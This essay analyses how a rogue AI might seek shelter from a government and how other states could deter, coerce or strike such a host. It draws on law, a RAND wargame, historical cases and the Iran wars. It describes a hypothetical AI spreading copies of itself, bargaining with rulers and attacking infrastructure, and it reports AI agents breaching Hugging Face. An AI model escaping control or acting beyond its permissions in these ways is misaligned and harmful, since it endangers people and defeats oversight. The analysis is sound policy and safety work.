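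A host by definition knows what it is doing, which makes its legal position worse. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships. It ruled that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. A government that sheltered an AI while it attacked foreign hospitals would be breaching that duty. The breach would entitle the victim to reparation, but not automatically to use force. In a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States, the court decided that supplying rebels with weapons or logistical support does not in itself amount to an armed attack, and supplying an AI with chips and electricity looks similar.

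A host state could become legally responsible for an AI's attacks if its ruler publicly claimed credit for them. After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the International Court of Justice ruled that the initial seizure was not an act of the Iranian state, but that the occupation became one once Iran's leaders approved it and decided to prolong it.

### Whether an AI can be the attacker

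Article 51 of the UN Charter does not specify who must carry out the armed attack. Some lawyers have extended it from states to militant groups, but those groups are made up of people, who can form intentions and stand trial. An AI has no legal personality, and no court has decided whether it could commit an armed attack.

One way around the problem is to look only at the effects. Many governments accept that a cyberattack can count as an armed attack if it does as much damage as bombs would. A country whose power grid had failed would have the same need to stop the cause whether or not a person was behind it. Another approach would treat the AI as a weapon and the state that runs its servers as the attacker. That is harder to argue if the host doesn't control the AI, and a host could exploit this by insisting it had given no orders.

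The legal case for attacking the host would be weakest if the AI had not yet attacked anyone. Some governments claim a right to act against an imminent attack, but sheltering such an AI is not obviously a sign of one. The MIRI drafts avoid this difficulty by asserting that superintelligence threatens everyone so quickly that states may have to act in self-defence before it attacks. Few governments today read Article 51 so broadly. Frightened governments might attack anyway and justify it later, so the law is more likely to affect how many others support them than whether they act.

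### What American players did in an exercise

Someone would first have to establish who was behind an attack, and this proved decisive in the closest thing to a rehearsal, an exercise called Robot Insurgency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise, which RAND ran four times over two months from spring 2025. In each two-hour session, players took the parts of the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. Current or former officials filled 17 of the 50 places across the four runs, and analysts filled the other 33. The third run included only one current or former official, while the fourth consisted entirely of them.

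The exercise had two turns. In the first, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. Intelligence reports described similar attacks elsewhere in the world, but nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players knew that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had started to take over factories, and nobody knew their goals.

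What the players wanted to do depended on whom they blamed.

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response | Relations with China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first elsewhere, for example around Taiwan | Confrontation |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Chinese participation desirable |
| A rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Rapid cooperation |

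The players thought the United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking for its help against a rogue AI. Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attack might have compromised. In every run, players wanted Washington to have set up a back channel to Beijing before the crisis. The two governments have since agreed on their incident channel.

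In the scenario, the agents were loose in computer systems around the world and no government was protecting them, so the exercise can't show whether Americans would choose to attack a host. A host would combine two situations that the players treated as opposites. An AI would have carried out the attack, which calls for cooperation, but a government would be shielding it, which might call for confrontation. Washington could conceivably do both by working with China against North Korea, but that would be much harder if the host were Russia.

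The players also asked for ways to trace an AI agent to its origin or owner, and to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. Such tools might lead investigators to a data centre outside Pyongyang, but would not show what Kim Jong Un knew about it. His best defence would be to claim that North Korea was also a victim and that the AI had broken into its computers.

Other governments could test that claim by demanding that Kim shut the data centre down and admit inspectors within a few days. A government that really was a victim would have reason to agree. Refusal would show that he was unwilling to stop the AI, which is what the unwilling or unable doctrine requires. It would not prove that he had invited the AI, since North Korea might refuse inspectors for other reasons. The ultimatum could also give a frightened host a way out, because he could hand over the AI and still claim he had never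 sheltered it.

The players all answered as Americans, and a Chinese or Indian group might have reacted quite differently. RAND presents the results as an initial view of the issues, not a forecast. Still, the exercise gives some reason to think that a government sheltering an AI would be in more danger if Washington regarded the attack as that government's own.

### If the AI has copies elsewhere

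Even with good evidence and a strong legal case, an attacker might not be able to destroy the AI by bombing its host. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers what the United States could do alone and at short notice against an AI that threatens a catastrophe and has spread around the world, or soon will. Vermeer leaves out physical strikes on power and computing sites because he initially judged that they would be difficult to carry out on a global scale.

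The options he does examine also have serious problems. One is to set off nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. Covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations, and ordinary buildings would protect much of the equipment inside. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the detonations for the start of a war. The other two options are shutting down the internet and releasing specialised AI programs to hunt the rogue one. He concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, and that preventing such a situation matters most.

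If copies of the AI were already running in many countries, destroying one host's data centre would punish the government without removing the danger. The threat of attack would then be less believable, because a president would be more willing to risk a war that ended the danger than one that left the AI running elsewhere. An AI that understood this could spread copies of itself before approaching any government, and then truthfully tell a ruler that bombing his country would not get rid of it.

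Even if copies of the AI would survive elsewhere, other governments could have good reasons to strike its host. Scattered copies on stolen servers are probably less dangerous than a system with thousands of chips and an army to guard them, so an attack might set the AI back a long way. It could also deter other governments from accepting a similar offer. If the AI had no other copies, its host would be an especially attractive target, because one successful strike might destroy the AI.

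### Two hosts of Osama bin Laden

The nearest historical cases of a government sheltering something dangerous that it did not control involve Osama bin Laden, the founder of al-Qaeda. He lived in Sudan for about four years and then in Afghanistan. Both governments faced sanctions and demands over terrorism, but they responded differently.

The United States put Sudan on its list of state sponsors of terrorism in 1993. Two years later, gunmen with links to Sudan tried to kill President Hosni Mubarak of Egypt while he was visiting Ethiopia. The Security Council demanded that Sudan hand over three suspects, and in April 1996 it told other states to reduce Sudan's diplomatic presence. Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United States were also pressing Sudan over Osama bin Laden, whom it was hosting. His businesses were doing badly, so he had become less useful to Sudan as the foreign pressure grew.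 He left for Afghanistan in May 1996.

Sudan gained little by making bin Laden leave. The United States imposed a full trade embargo in November 1997, and in August 1998 it destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum with cruise missiles, claiming on disputed evidence that the plant was linked to chemical weapons and to bin Laden. A ruler deciding whether to turn away an AI could easily read this as a betrayal, although the United States had other complaints against Sudan, including the war in its south. Making bin Laden leave also did not protect other countries, because he planned far worse attacks from his new home. An AI expelled by one government could likewise go on to do more harm from another country.

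Bin Laden came to Afghanistan without an invitation from the Taliban and was already there when they captured the capital, Kabul, in September 1996. After al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa in August 1998, killing more than 200 people, the United States fired cruise missiles at his training camps. The Security Council froze Taliban funds and banned their flights in 1999, then added an arms embargo in December 2000. The Taliban still refused to give him up. His fighters were helping them in a civil war, and their leader, Mullah Omar, regarded him as a guest he was obliged to protect.

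By the summer of 2001 the Taliban seemed to fit the four-premise argument well. Only three governments recognised them, they were under UN sanctions, and they had survived a missile attack. On 11 September al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States. President George W. Bush demanded bin Laden's surrender, and the Taliban refused again. American bombing began on 7 October, and by early December the Taliban had lost their last major city. Hardly any government opposed the war, and Russia and Iran helped the Americans.

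The Taliban kept power for three years after the embassy bombings while openly sheltering Osama bin Laden, who was responsible for them. They lost it because of a much larger attack that they had not carried out. The American commission that investigated 11 September reported that Mullah Omar had initially opposed a major attack on the United States. A state hosting a rogue AI would take the same kind of risk, because how much it lost would depend on what the AI did next, which it could not control.

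Two cases can't establish a general pattern, and these differ in more ways than the hosts' choices. Sudan never faced the pressure that the Taliban did after 11 September, so nobody knows whether it would have given way. The Taliban also returned to power in 2021, although Mullah Omar had died in hiding eight years earlier. When an American drone killed bin Laden's successor, Ayman al-Zawahiri, in Kabul in July 2022, Washington accused the Taliban of sheltering him but did not go to war to overthrow them again. He was no longer directing attacks on the scale of 11 September, and the United States had just ended a twenty-year war in Afghanistan.

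### How governments responded in 2026

Governments reacted far more mildly when AI agents actually broke into other organisations' computers. After OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face in July 2026, the main official response in Washington was to investigate the company. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry (Axios, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*, September 2026). At the end of September, an official of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating several AI companies. That investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, so it was not simply a reaction to the incident (Axios, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety*, September 2026).

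This is only weak evidence of how governments would treat a host. OpenAI was within reach of American law, it moved to contain the agents once it discovered what they had done, and the breach killed nobody. Washington had no foreign government to threaten and no reason to use force. Still, the response suggests that an AI breaking into someone else's computers will not by itself lead to a military attack. A host would be in much greater danger if the AI had killed people and the host refused to turn it off.

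## How far nuclear weapons protect a host

Even a government willing to attack a host would have to consider how the host might retaliate. Russia has thousands of nuclear warheads, North Korea has dozens and Iran has none. Israel and the United States have fought two wars against Iran since June 2025. Nobody has bombed North Korea since the Korean War ended in 1953, and only Ukraine, which was already fighting off a Russian invasion, has regularly struck Russia. Nuclear weapons therefore seem to protect a regime well. But a host also has to protect a data centre, and deterring every missile strike, act of sabotage and hack is much harder than deterring an invasion.

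### What nuclear weapons deter

A regime that used a nuclear weapon against the United States or one of its allies would probably not survive the response. Its threat to do so is therefore most believable when it is about to lose everything anyway, for example during an invasion. A ruler who used one after losing only a data centre would be risking the country for revenge. In 1965 the American political scientist Glenn Snyder described what became known as the stability-instability paradox, in which two sides that are confident neither will start a nuclear war may each feel freer to use smaller amounts of force.

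India's strikes on Pakistan in May 2025 are the closest parallel to an attack on a nuclear-armed host. Gunmen had killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir, and India accused Pakistan of sheltering the group responsible, which Pakistan denied. Each country has well over a hundred warheads. India bombed nine sites that it linked to militants and at first avoided Pakistani military bases. Within four days the two sides were attacking each other's air bases, and they then agreed to a ceasefire. Pakistan's nuclear weapons did not prevent the strikes, though they probably helped keep them limited. Anyone planning a single strike on a data centre would worry that it could escalate as quickly.

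The political scientist Vipin Narang argued in *Nuclear Strategy in the Modern Era* (2014) that merely owning nuclear weapons does little to deter conventional attacks. In his account, Pakistan discouraged Indian retaliation by preparing to use nuclear weapons early in a war. The events of 2025 suggest that even this threat has limits. North Korea made a similar threat in a law adopted in September 2022, which permits nuclear use if an attack on its leaders or important strategic sites seems imminent. Kim Jong Un could claim that a data centre was such a site.

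Sabotage is harder to deter, because the victim may not know who did it or may prefer not to admit that it happened. Former American officials told reporters in 2015 that the United States had tried to damage North Korea's nuclear programme with a computer worm like Stuxnet, but could not get it into the isolated machines. American newspapers later reported that President Obama had ordered more cyber and electronic attacks on the country's missile tests. North Korea never responded to any of this with military force. The worm's failure suggests that good isolation would protect a hosted AI better than warheads would, but isolation would also make the country less useful to the AI.

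### Two wars against Iran

Israel began the first war on 13 June 2025 by attacking Iranian nuclear sites, missile bases, commanders and scientists. On 22 June American bombers dropped fourteen 30,000-pound bombs on the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz, and a submarine fired cruise missiles at a third site, Isfahan. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel and a few at an American base in Qatar. A ceasefire followed on 24 June.

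The second war began on 28 February 2026 with hundreds of strikes, which killed the supreme leader that day. By the ceasefire of 8 April, US Central Command claimed to have destroyed more than 150 Iranian ships. Israel and the United States had also hit missile factories and many launchers. But Iran's highly enriched uranium was still in the country, probably buried at the sites bombed the year before, according to Associated Press' *Here’s where things stand after a tentative, 2-week Iran ceasefire took effect* (2026). Iran had not enriched any more since that earlier bombing.

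Iran retaliated far more heavily than in 2025. It launched over 5,000 drones and 2,100 ballistic missiles in less than six weeks, according to an American institute with close ties to the Israeli military. One drone killed six American soldiers at a command post in Kuwait. Iran also closed the Strait of Hormuz to most shipping.

A preliminary deal in June required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium in return for temporary sanctions waivers (Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026)). It collapsed in July after Iran attacked commercial ships. By the end of November, American forces were escorting ships through the Strait of Hormuz, and Iran was offering to open it within two days if Washington met demands that included lifting the blockade, according to Anews' *Iran says US drone struck fishing boat in Hormuz* (2026). On 1 December, Iranian officials claimed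 to have "clear, specific" plans to force an end to the blockade and threatened that if Iran could not export oil, nobody in the region would (Ya Libnan's *Iran vows to break stalemate* (2026)).

Iran had relied on its missiles, its allied militias and its position on the strait to deter an attack. These failed twice, perhaps because the attackers expected little harm from them. Israel had badly weakened the militias, and Iran's response in June 2025 had been limited. The second war has been much more expensive. The Pentagon put its military spending on the war at $48.3 billion by November 2026, and many observers partly blamed the war for the Republicans' loss of control of Congress that month. The next president to consider bombing Iran may hesitate longer. But Iran has also lost much of its ability to retaliate, and without a nuclear weapon it remains by far the easiest of the three states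 to attack.

### Why the United States did not strike North Korea

In May 1994 North Korea began unloading fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon. The fuel contained enough plutonium for about five bombs. William Perry, the American defence secretary, had a plan to destroy the site with cruise missiles and stealth aircraft. He was confident it would work without spreading radiation, but he thought it likely to start a war. Military planners estimated that the first 90 days of a war would kill or wound 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean troops, according to Don Oberdorfer's history *The Two Koreas*. Perry preferred sanctions and reinforcements. In June former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang and revived negotiations, and in October North Korea agreed to freeze the reactor.

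North Korea had at most one or two crude nuclear devices in 1994, so nuclear retaliation can hardly have been the main reason for American restraint. Planners feared North Korea's artillery, because Seoul is only about 50 kilometres from the border. RAND researchers estimated in 2020 that nearly 6,000 North Korean guns and rocket launchers could reach major South Korean population centres. In the worst case they examined, an hour of firing would kill or wound more than 200,000 people. Most of the guns cannot reach central Seoul, and a longer bombardment would not continue at the same rate because the guns would come under attack once they began firing.

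By 2017 North Korea had nuclear weapons and was testing missiles that could reach the American mainland. Some of Donald Trump's advisers considered a "bloody nose" strike, a limited attack meant to frighten Kim without starting a war. Victor Cha, whom the White House had planned to nominate as ambassador to Seoul, objected and lost the post. He pointed out that the plan's supporters thought Kim too reckless to be deterred from using his weapons, yet expected him to be careful enough not to retaliate. He also doubted that a strike would do more than delay the weapons programme, and warned that it would endanger 230,000 Americans in South Korea. The Pentagon told legislators that only a ground invasion could find and destroy every nuclear site with complete certainty. A congressional research report estimated that 30,000 to 300,000 people could die in the first days of fighting, even if North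 Korea used no nuclear weapons.

All of these arguments would apply to bombing a North Korean data centre. An attacker could reduce the danger by telling Kim at once that the strike was over and that his government and warheads were not targets. But Kim would have only minutes to decide whether to believe this, and he might doubt it because the United States and Israel began their last war on Iran by killing its leader.

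### Ukrainian strikes on Russia

Ukraine has attacked targets that Russia might have been expected to protect with nuclear threats. In December 2022 its drones hit the Engels air base, which is hundreds of kilometres from the front and houses some of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers. In August 2024 its troops invaded the Russian region of Kursk and held part of it for months. On 1 June 2025 it launched 117 drones from lorries that its agents had driven close to several bomber bases, including one in Siberia more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. American officials thought it had hit about 20 and destroyed perhaps half of those.

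Under Russia's published nuclear doctrine, an attack that disrupts its nuclear forces can justify nuclear use. Russia responded to Ukraine's 2025 raid on its bomber bases with missiles and drones, as it had been doing for three years. An attack that damages part of a nuclear force therefore does not automatically lead to nuclear war. A data centre would be a less sensitive target than a bomber base, unless the Kremlin had come to depend on the AI running there.

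The United States has been much more cautious than Ukraine. It refused to send troops or enforce a no-fly zone, and until November 2024 it did not let Ukraine fire American long-range missiles deep into Russia. Ukraine was already under attack, so it had less to lose by striking back. For an American president, bombing a Russian data centre would mean entering a war with Russia, which presidents have avoided since 1945. A president might still approve sabotage that Russia could not easily trace.

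### How exposed data centres are

On 1 March 2026, the day after the second war began, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another strike damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, considers this the first confirmed military attack on one of the few cloud companies that run data centres on the largest scale (Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*).

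The drones could stop the computers working without destroying them. Amazon reported structural damage, loss of power and water damage from putting out fires. Authorities cut the electricity to one cluster of buildings. Around 60 services failed (404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*), and the outage affected financial institutions (Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes*). Amazon warned customers to expect a "prolonged" recovery (Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026)).

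Amazon divides each region into separate zones so that customers can keep working if one fails. The strikes disabled two of the three Emirati zones at once. Spreading computers over a few sites is a good precaution against fires and power cuts, but an enemy can attack several sites.

A large AI data centre is also difficult to hide or harden. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* describes research from the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory on what such sites need. One in Indiana draws an estimated 751 megawatts. Racks that use more than 100 kilowatts need liquid cooling, and older data centres must be rebuilt to run them. An attacker could use missiles or a cyberattack to target the power supply or cooling rather than the chips. Iran threatened a $30 billion AI data centre in the Emirates but did not attack it.

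The Amazon buildings were commercial sites in a country that was not expecting to fight. A host could protect its data centre far better by surrounding it with air defences or building it underground. Burial protects chips from drones and most bombs, but chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, which has to leave the mountain. At about 1.4 kilowatts for each of Nvidia's H100 chips, including cooling, 1,000 chips would give off 1.4 megawatts and 10,000 would give off 14. The vents and pipes that carry this heat out would show up on thermal images and give bombers a target. At Fordow, which lies under some 80 metres of rock, American bombs went down two ventilation shafts. Few countries besides the United States have weapons that could do this, so burial would protect a host quite well against everyone else.

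Dispersal could be more effective. A standard cabinet holds 32 processors, which might be enough to run one copy of a large model on about 45 kilowatts. A government could put such cabinets in dozens of barracks and office basements, and an attacker would struggle to find them all. The copies could share work over ordinary networks. But training a more powerful successor normally takes thousands of processors with very fast connections between them, so dispersal would seriously limit an AI trying to improve itself. Dispersal would also require more guards and technicians, who might talk.

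A host could also place the data centre in a crowded city. The laws of war forbid using civilians as a shield, but they also forbid attacks that would harm civilians excessively compared with the expected military advantage. An attacker who believed the AI might kill millions would accept many more civilian deaths than one who wanted to stop a series of bank thefts. Israel and the United States have bombed targets in Tehran, so an Iranian government could not rely much on this protection. North Korea or Russia could instead put the computers inside a nuclear weapons base. Attackers would have to worry that the host might mistake their strike for the start of an attack on its nuclear forces. The physicist James Acton has warned that mixing nuclear and non-nuclear military systems could start a nuclear war through such a mistake.

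Nuclear weapons can therefore protect a ruler without protecting his data centre. In the earlier example, a regime that was certain nobody would remove it still had an expected loss of 5.7 from hosting. If other governments destroyed the data centre on finding it, before the AI had delivered anything, the regime's expected gain would be 3.2, so hosting would not be worthwhile.

### Whether a greater danger would justify the risk

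Governments might take larger risks against an AI they thought could kill everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued in *Time* magazine in March 2023 that countries should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. He wanted nuclear powers to accept some risk of nuclear war if necessary to prevent large AI training runs.

This reasoning can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose a president thinks a hosted AI has a 1 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people, and that bombing its data centre would halve that chance. Bombing would then save 40 million lives on average. If the host is North Korea, and bombing it carries a 10 percent chance of a war that kills 5 million people, it would also kill 500,000 people on average. The attack looks worthwhile by a wide margin, and would still save more lives than it took unless the AI's chance of killing everyone were 1 in 8,000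 or lower.

An attack is harder to justify if the host is Russia. A 2022 study in the journal *Nature Food* estimated that a full nuclear war between Russia and the United States could kill more than 5 billion people, mostly through famine. Even a 1 percent chance of such a war would mean 50 million expected deaths, more than the number of lives the attack would save. A president who would bomb North Korea out of fear of AI might therefore leave Russia alone.

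Probably no government would decide this way. The president's advisers would disagree about the danger from the AI, perhaps by a factor of a thousand, while the artillery near Seoul is easy to count. South Korea would suffer many of the deaths and would probably object. In January 2017 Trump promised that North Korea would not develop a nuclear weapon able to reach the United States. North Korea tested its first intercontinental missile that July, and he did not attack.

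American officials have sometimes acted on small probabilities. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, Vice President Dick Cheney argued in November 2001 that if there was a 1 percent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if it were certain. But the United States only pressed nuclear-armed Pakistan to detain the scientists, while it invaded Iraq, which had no nuclear weapons. This suggests that fear of a rogue AI would put Iran in much more danger of attack than North Korea or Russia, even if all three made the same bargain with it.

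A ruler could not be sure of this, however. Nobody has had to decide whether to attack a nuclear power that was sheltering an AI widely thought capable of killing everyone. If the AI had already caused a disaster, the pressure to attack could be far greater than in 2017.

### Iran's debate about a bomb

Many Iranian officials have concluded from the two wars that their country needs a stronger deterrent. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s U.S.‑Iran Ceasefire Deal Is a Costly Return to Prewar Conditions* (2026) argued in June that the war had given Iran new reason to believe that only a nuclear weapon would have prevented the attack. The late supreme leader had declared such weapons forbidden under Islam, but calls to reconsider grew within weeks of his death, as the Revolutionary Guards became more powerful (Reuters' *Calls for a nuclear bomb become louder in Iran*, 2026).

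By the autumn these calls had spread well beyond a few hardliners. On 18 October Ahmad Naderi, a member of the parliament's leadership, suggested that Mojtaba Khamenei might revise his father's ruling. Six days later a hardline party demanded that Iran leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and argued that the recent wars proved Iran needed nuclear weapons. A former foreign minister claimed that all 290 members of parliament would support withdrawal if Khamenei agreed. Khatiri (2026) collected these statements in *Iran considers leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty*. On 12 November the clerics of the Assembly of Experts called it an "unavoidable necessity" to consider leaving the treaty and to review Iran's military doctrine, according to Naharnet's *Clerics say Iran should consider withdrawal from nuclear treaty* (2026). Later that month a senior general said that Islamic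 rulings on nuclear weapons could change, according to Goldberg's *Could Iran legalize nuclear bombs?* (2026).

None of these statements is a decision to build a bomb. Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, said in early November that Iran had not decided whether to change its doctrine. President Pezeshkian still supports a peaceful programme, and the former diplomat Kourosh Ahmadi warned that trying to build a bomb could increase the risk of an attack (UA.News' *More officials in Iran support revising nuclear doctrine*). The public threats may also be a bargaining tactic. During more than two decades of negotiations, Iran has threatened to reconsider its membership of the NPT but has never left (Al-Monitor, 2026).

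A rogue AI might use this debate to its advantage by offering to help Iran design a weapon, or to protect the programme from the spies who exposed much of the last one. A government that expects another attack would value few offers more. But Iran would remain vulnerable for the months or years it took to build a usable weapon, and an enemy that discovered the AI during that time would have a second reason to bomb the country.

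## Whether a regime that expects to lose would take the risk

Iranian advocates of a nuclear weapon argue that not building one failed to protect their country. Iran's rulers could reason the same way about a rogue AI's offer. If a ruler expects air strikes, bankruptcy or a coup whether or not he hosts the AI, threats give him little reason to refuse, and he may gamble recklessly on hosting it rather than accept a slow defeat.

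### Making refusal worthwhile

Thomas Schelling pointed out that "One more step and I shoot" works as a threat only if it implies "And if you stop I won't." Someone who expects to be shot either way has no reason to stop. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021) that scholars have concentrated on the threat and neglected the promise. Power makes a state's threats more believable but its promises less so, because a strong state can easily come back with another demand. They think strong states therefore need a reputation for leaving others alone once they comply.

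Cebul and his co-authors tested this in March 2018 on 1,028 Americans, who imagined advising their government in a crisis set in 2025. China was demanding that the United States recognise its claim to islands under Japanese control. The scenario varied whether China or the United States was militarily superior in the region, and whether China had kept an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam or pressed Vietnam for more. On a five-point scale, Chinese superiority made China's threat about 0.4 points more believable and its promise about 0.2 points less. A record of restraint made the promise about 0.3 points more believable without weakening the threat, and made respondents about 13 percent less willing to resist.

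Chinese superiority also made the respondents less willing to resist, so a stronger threat can work even when it reduces trust somewhat. Ordinary Americans' views about distant islands are a poor guide to how a dictator would think about his own survival, though he presumably has more reason than they did to worry about what happens after he complies.

In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) describes an "assurance dilemma", in which whatever a government does to make its threat more believable tends to make its promise of restraint less believable. By the counts he cites, American threats have succeeded only 18 to 31 percent of the time. He gives several reasons why a state might expect punishment even if it complies, and all of them apply to hosting a rogue AI. Iran could turn away an AI and still face punishment over its nuclear programme. Israel might attack Iran even if Washington were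 satisfied. A government that admitted an AI had contacted it might reveal which officials had answered, and so invite new demands.

Pauly suggests that the threatening state control allies who could spoil the bargain, share what it already knows with the target, and separate its demands so that meeting one of them brings some relief. The promise to spare a state that complies does not have to be perfect, because a state may accept some risk of undeserved punishment to avoid something worse.

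Other governments would find it unusually hard to reward a state for refusing a rogue AI, because they might never learn that the AI had made an offer. If they rewarded every reported refusal, states could invent offers. They could instead reward a state for handing over the AI's messages or letting inspectors into its data centres, but either would expose a secretive regime to outside scrutiny.

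Schelling also noticed that a state that only wants to prevent something has an advantage, because it can show restraint by doing nothing as long as the other side holds back. The United States is not bombing North Korea, so Kim Jong Un can see what he would be putting at risk. But Iran's rulers are under blockade even though, as far as anyone knows, they have so far refused to host a rogue AI.

The invented regime from earlier gained 8 from hosting and faced an expected loss of 3 if further sanctions were the only penalty. Suppose other governments now offer relief worth 20, which the regime will forfeit if they detect the AI, and the chance of detection is 60 percent. If the regime is sure the relief would come, hosting adds 12 to its expected loss, so it should refuse. If it sees only a one-in-five chance of getting the relief, hosting adds just 2.4, and it still expects a net gain. The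 promise changes the decision only if the regime sees at least a 42 percent chance that it will be kept.

### What earlier promises were worth

Libya agreed to give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in December 2003. Muammar Gaddafi had repeatedly sought and received assurances that Washington would not press for his removal, according to Cebul and colleagues. The United States lifted most of its trade sanctions within a year and took Libya off its list of state sponsors of terrorism in 2006. In March 2011, Western governments began bombing Gaddafi's forces to stop them crushing an uprising, and rebels killed him that October.

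The governments that bombed Libya could say that they had never promised to let Gaddafi attack civilians. Cebul and his co-authors call it arguable that the United States broke its word. The governments' defence would not reassure a ruler who expects to use force against his own people. But Gaddafi did get about seven years of trade and diplomatic acceptance, which he probably would not have had if he had kept his weapons programmes.

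The 2015 nuclear deal benefited Iran for a shorter time. Most of the sanctions relief began in January 2016, once inspectors had confirmed that Iran had dismantled much of its enrichment equipment. Its crude exports roughly doubled, to more than 2 million barrels a day, although many European banks avoided Iran for fear of the remaining American sanctions. Although inspectors repeatedly found Iran within the deal's main limits, President Trump left the deal in May 2018, partly because it did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups. His withdrawal showed that one American president could not bind the next. It also fit the pattern Pauly describes, in which a state meets one demand and is punished over others.

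Syria got sanctions relief quickly, but only after its ruler had fled. Trump announced the end of American sanctions in May 2025, five months after Bashar al-Assad fell, and the European Union lifted its economic sanctions the same month. Congress repealed the harshest American sanctions law that December. Syria's new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, had once led al-Qaeda's branch in the country, and the United States had offered $10 million for information leading to him, so a leader's terrible record does not rule out relief. A sitting dictator could conclude that sanctions end when the ruler goes, and that he therefore has no reason to cooperate. His generals might see the same example as a reason to remove him.

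The most recent promise of sanctions relief failed fastest. Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026) describes the memorandum that Trump and President Pezeshkian signed on 17 June. Both countries renounced force against each other, and the United States committed to ending all sanctions on Iran, including secondary and UN sanctions, in return for a nuclear settlement. Mojtaba Khamenei permitted it despite having a "different view" of the terms. Gulf Times' *After first talks US waives oil sanctions against Iran* (2026) reported that Washington waived its oil sanctions for 60 days on 22 June. Washington revoked the waiver on 7 July, according to Del Valle and Dymova's *US-Iran peace agreement in limbo after renewed strikes, sanctions*. The relief lasted 15 days, compared with 28 months for the relief that began in January 2016.

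However, Washington did not simply punish a state that had complied. Iran had agreed to let commercial ships through the Strait of Hormuz without charge for 60 days. Iran took this to mean it could manage the traffic and perhaps charge tolls later, but the United States disagreed, according to WTOP News' *What remains of the Iran deal as fighting rages* (2026). American forces set up another route along the coast of Oman, Iran attacked ships using it, and the fighting resumed. Financial Express' commentary *Anatomy of a failed ceasefire* (2026) blames a lack of trust and deliberately vague terms. By 25 July, the United States, Iran and Israel had between them violated nearly all of the memorandum's 14 points, according to a New York Times count cited in The Indian Express' *The Iran-US MoU ends today* (2026).

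Iranian officials tell a simpler story. Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi has said that Israel and then the United States attacked in June 2025 while Iran was preparing for a sixth round of nuclear talks (Iran Front Page's *Iranian FM* (2025)). In November 2026 he asked what use a new deal would be if the war started again two months later, according to the Greek news site Enikos. He leaves out Iran's own attacks on shipping, but his version is probably the one that circulates in Tehran. A promise influences a ruler only if he believes it, and this version would make it harder for Iran's rulers to believe an American promise to spare Iran for refusing an AI.

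### The relief each state can still hope for

Iran has the most to gain from sanctions relief. The June memorandum envisaged an end to the blockade and all sanctions, and a $300 billion reconstruction fund, though nobody had said where the money would come from. By mid-November Washington and Tehran were both acting as if time favoured them, and Tehran wanted Washington to move first (Khaleej Times' *Washington, Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* (2026)). Trump said on 20 November that Iran did not want a deal he could accept, and CBS News reported the same day that the United States and Israel were considering a new offensive (JNS's *Trump wants ‘real deal’ with Tehran that is ‘acceptable to me’* (2026)). A Qatari official said on 1 December that the parties were still exchanging messages (The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long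 deadlock* (2026)).

Iran might find smaller concessions easier to believe. In August and September the US Treasury suspended licences that had allowed academic and sports exchanges, some personal money transfers and emergency aircraft repairs, according to Libnanews' *Sanktionen gegen Iran* (2026). Washington could restore the licences in a day without settling the nuclear dispute. They are worth little compared with Iran's oil income, but if Washington kept a few small promises about AI, Iran would have some reason to believe a larger one.

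Sanctions relief for Russia depends mostly on Ukraine. An American peace plan of November 2025 proposed lifting sanctions in stages and inviting Russia back into the G8. In 2026 the United States temporarily eased its sanctions on Russian oil to lower prices. Vladimir Putin can therefore hope for relief without doing anything about AI. That makes relief harder to offer as a reward for refusing to host a rogue AI, but he could still lose it if one turned up in Russia.

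North Korea came closest to American sanctions relief in February 2019, when Kim met Trump in Hanoi. Kim offered to dismantle facilities at Yongbyon if the Security Council lifted the main economic sanctions of 2016 and 2017. Trump refused, and the talks failed. In September 2025 Kim said he would talk again only if Washington stopped demanding that he disarm. Most of the relief he gets now comes from China and Russia enforcing the sanctions loosely. Kim could fairly easily believe a Chinese promise to keep trading if he refuses to host a rogue AI, because China already trades with him.

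### Gambling for resurrection

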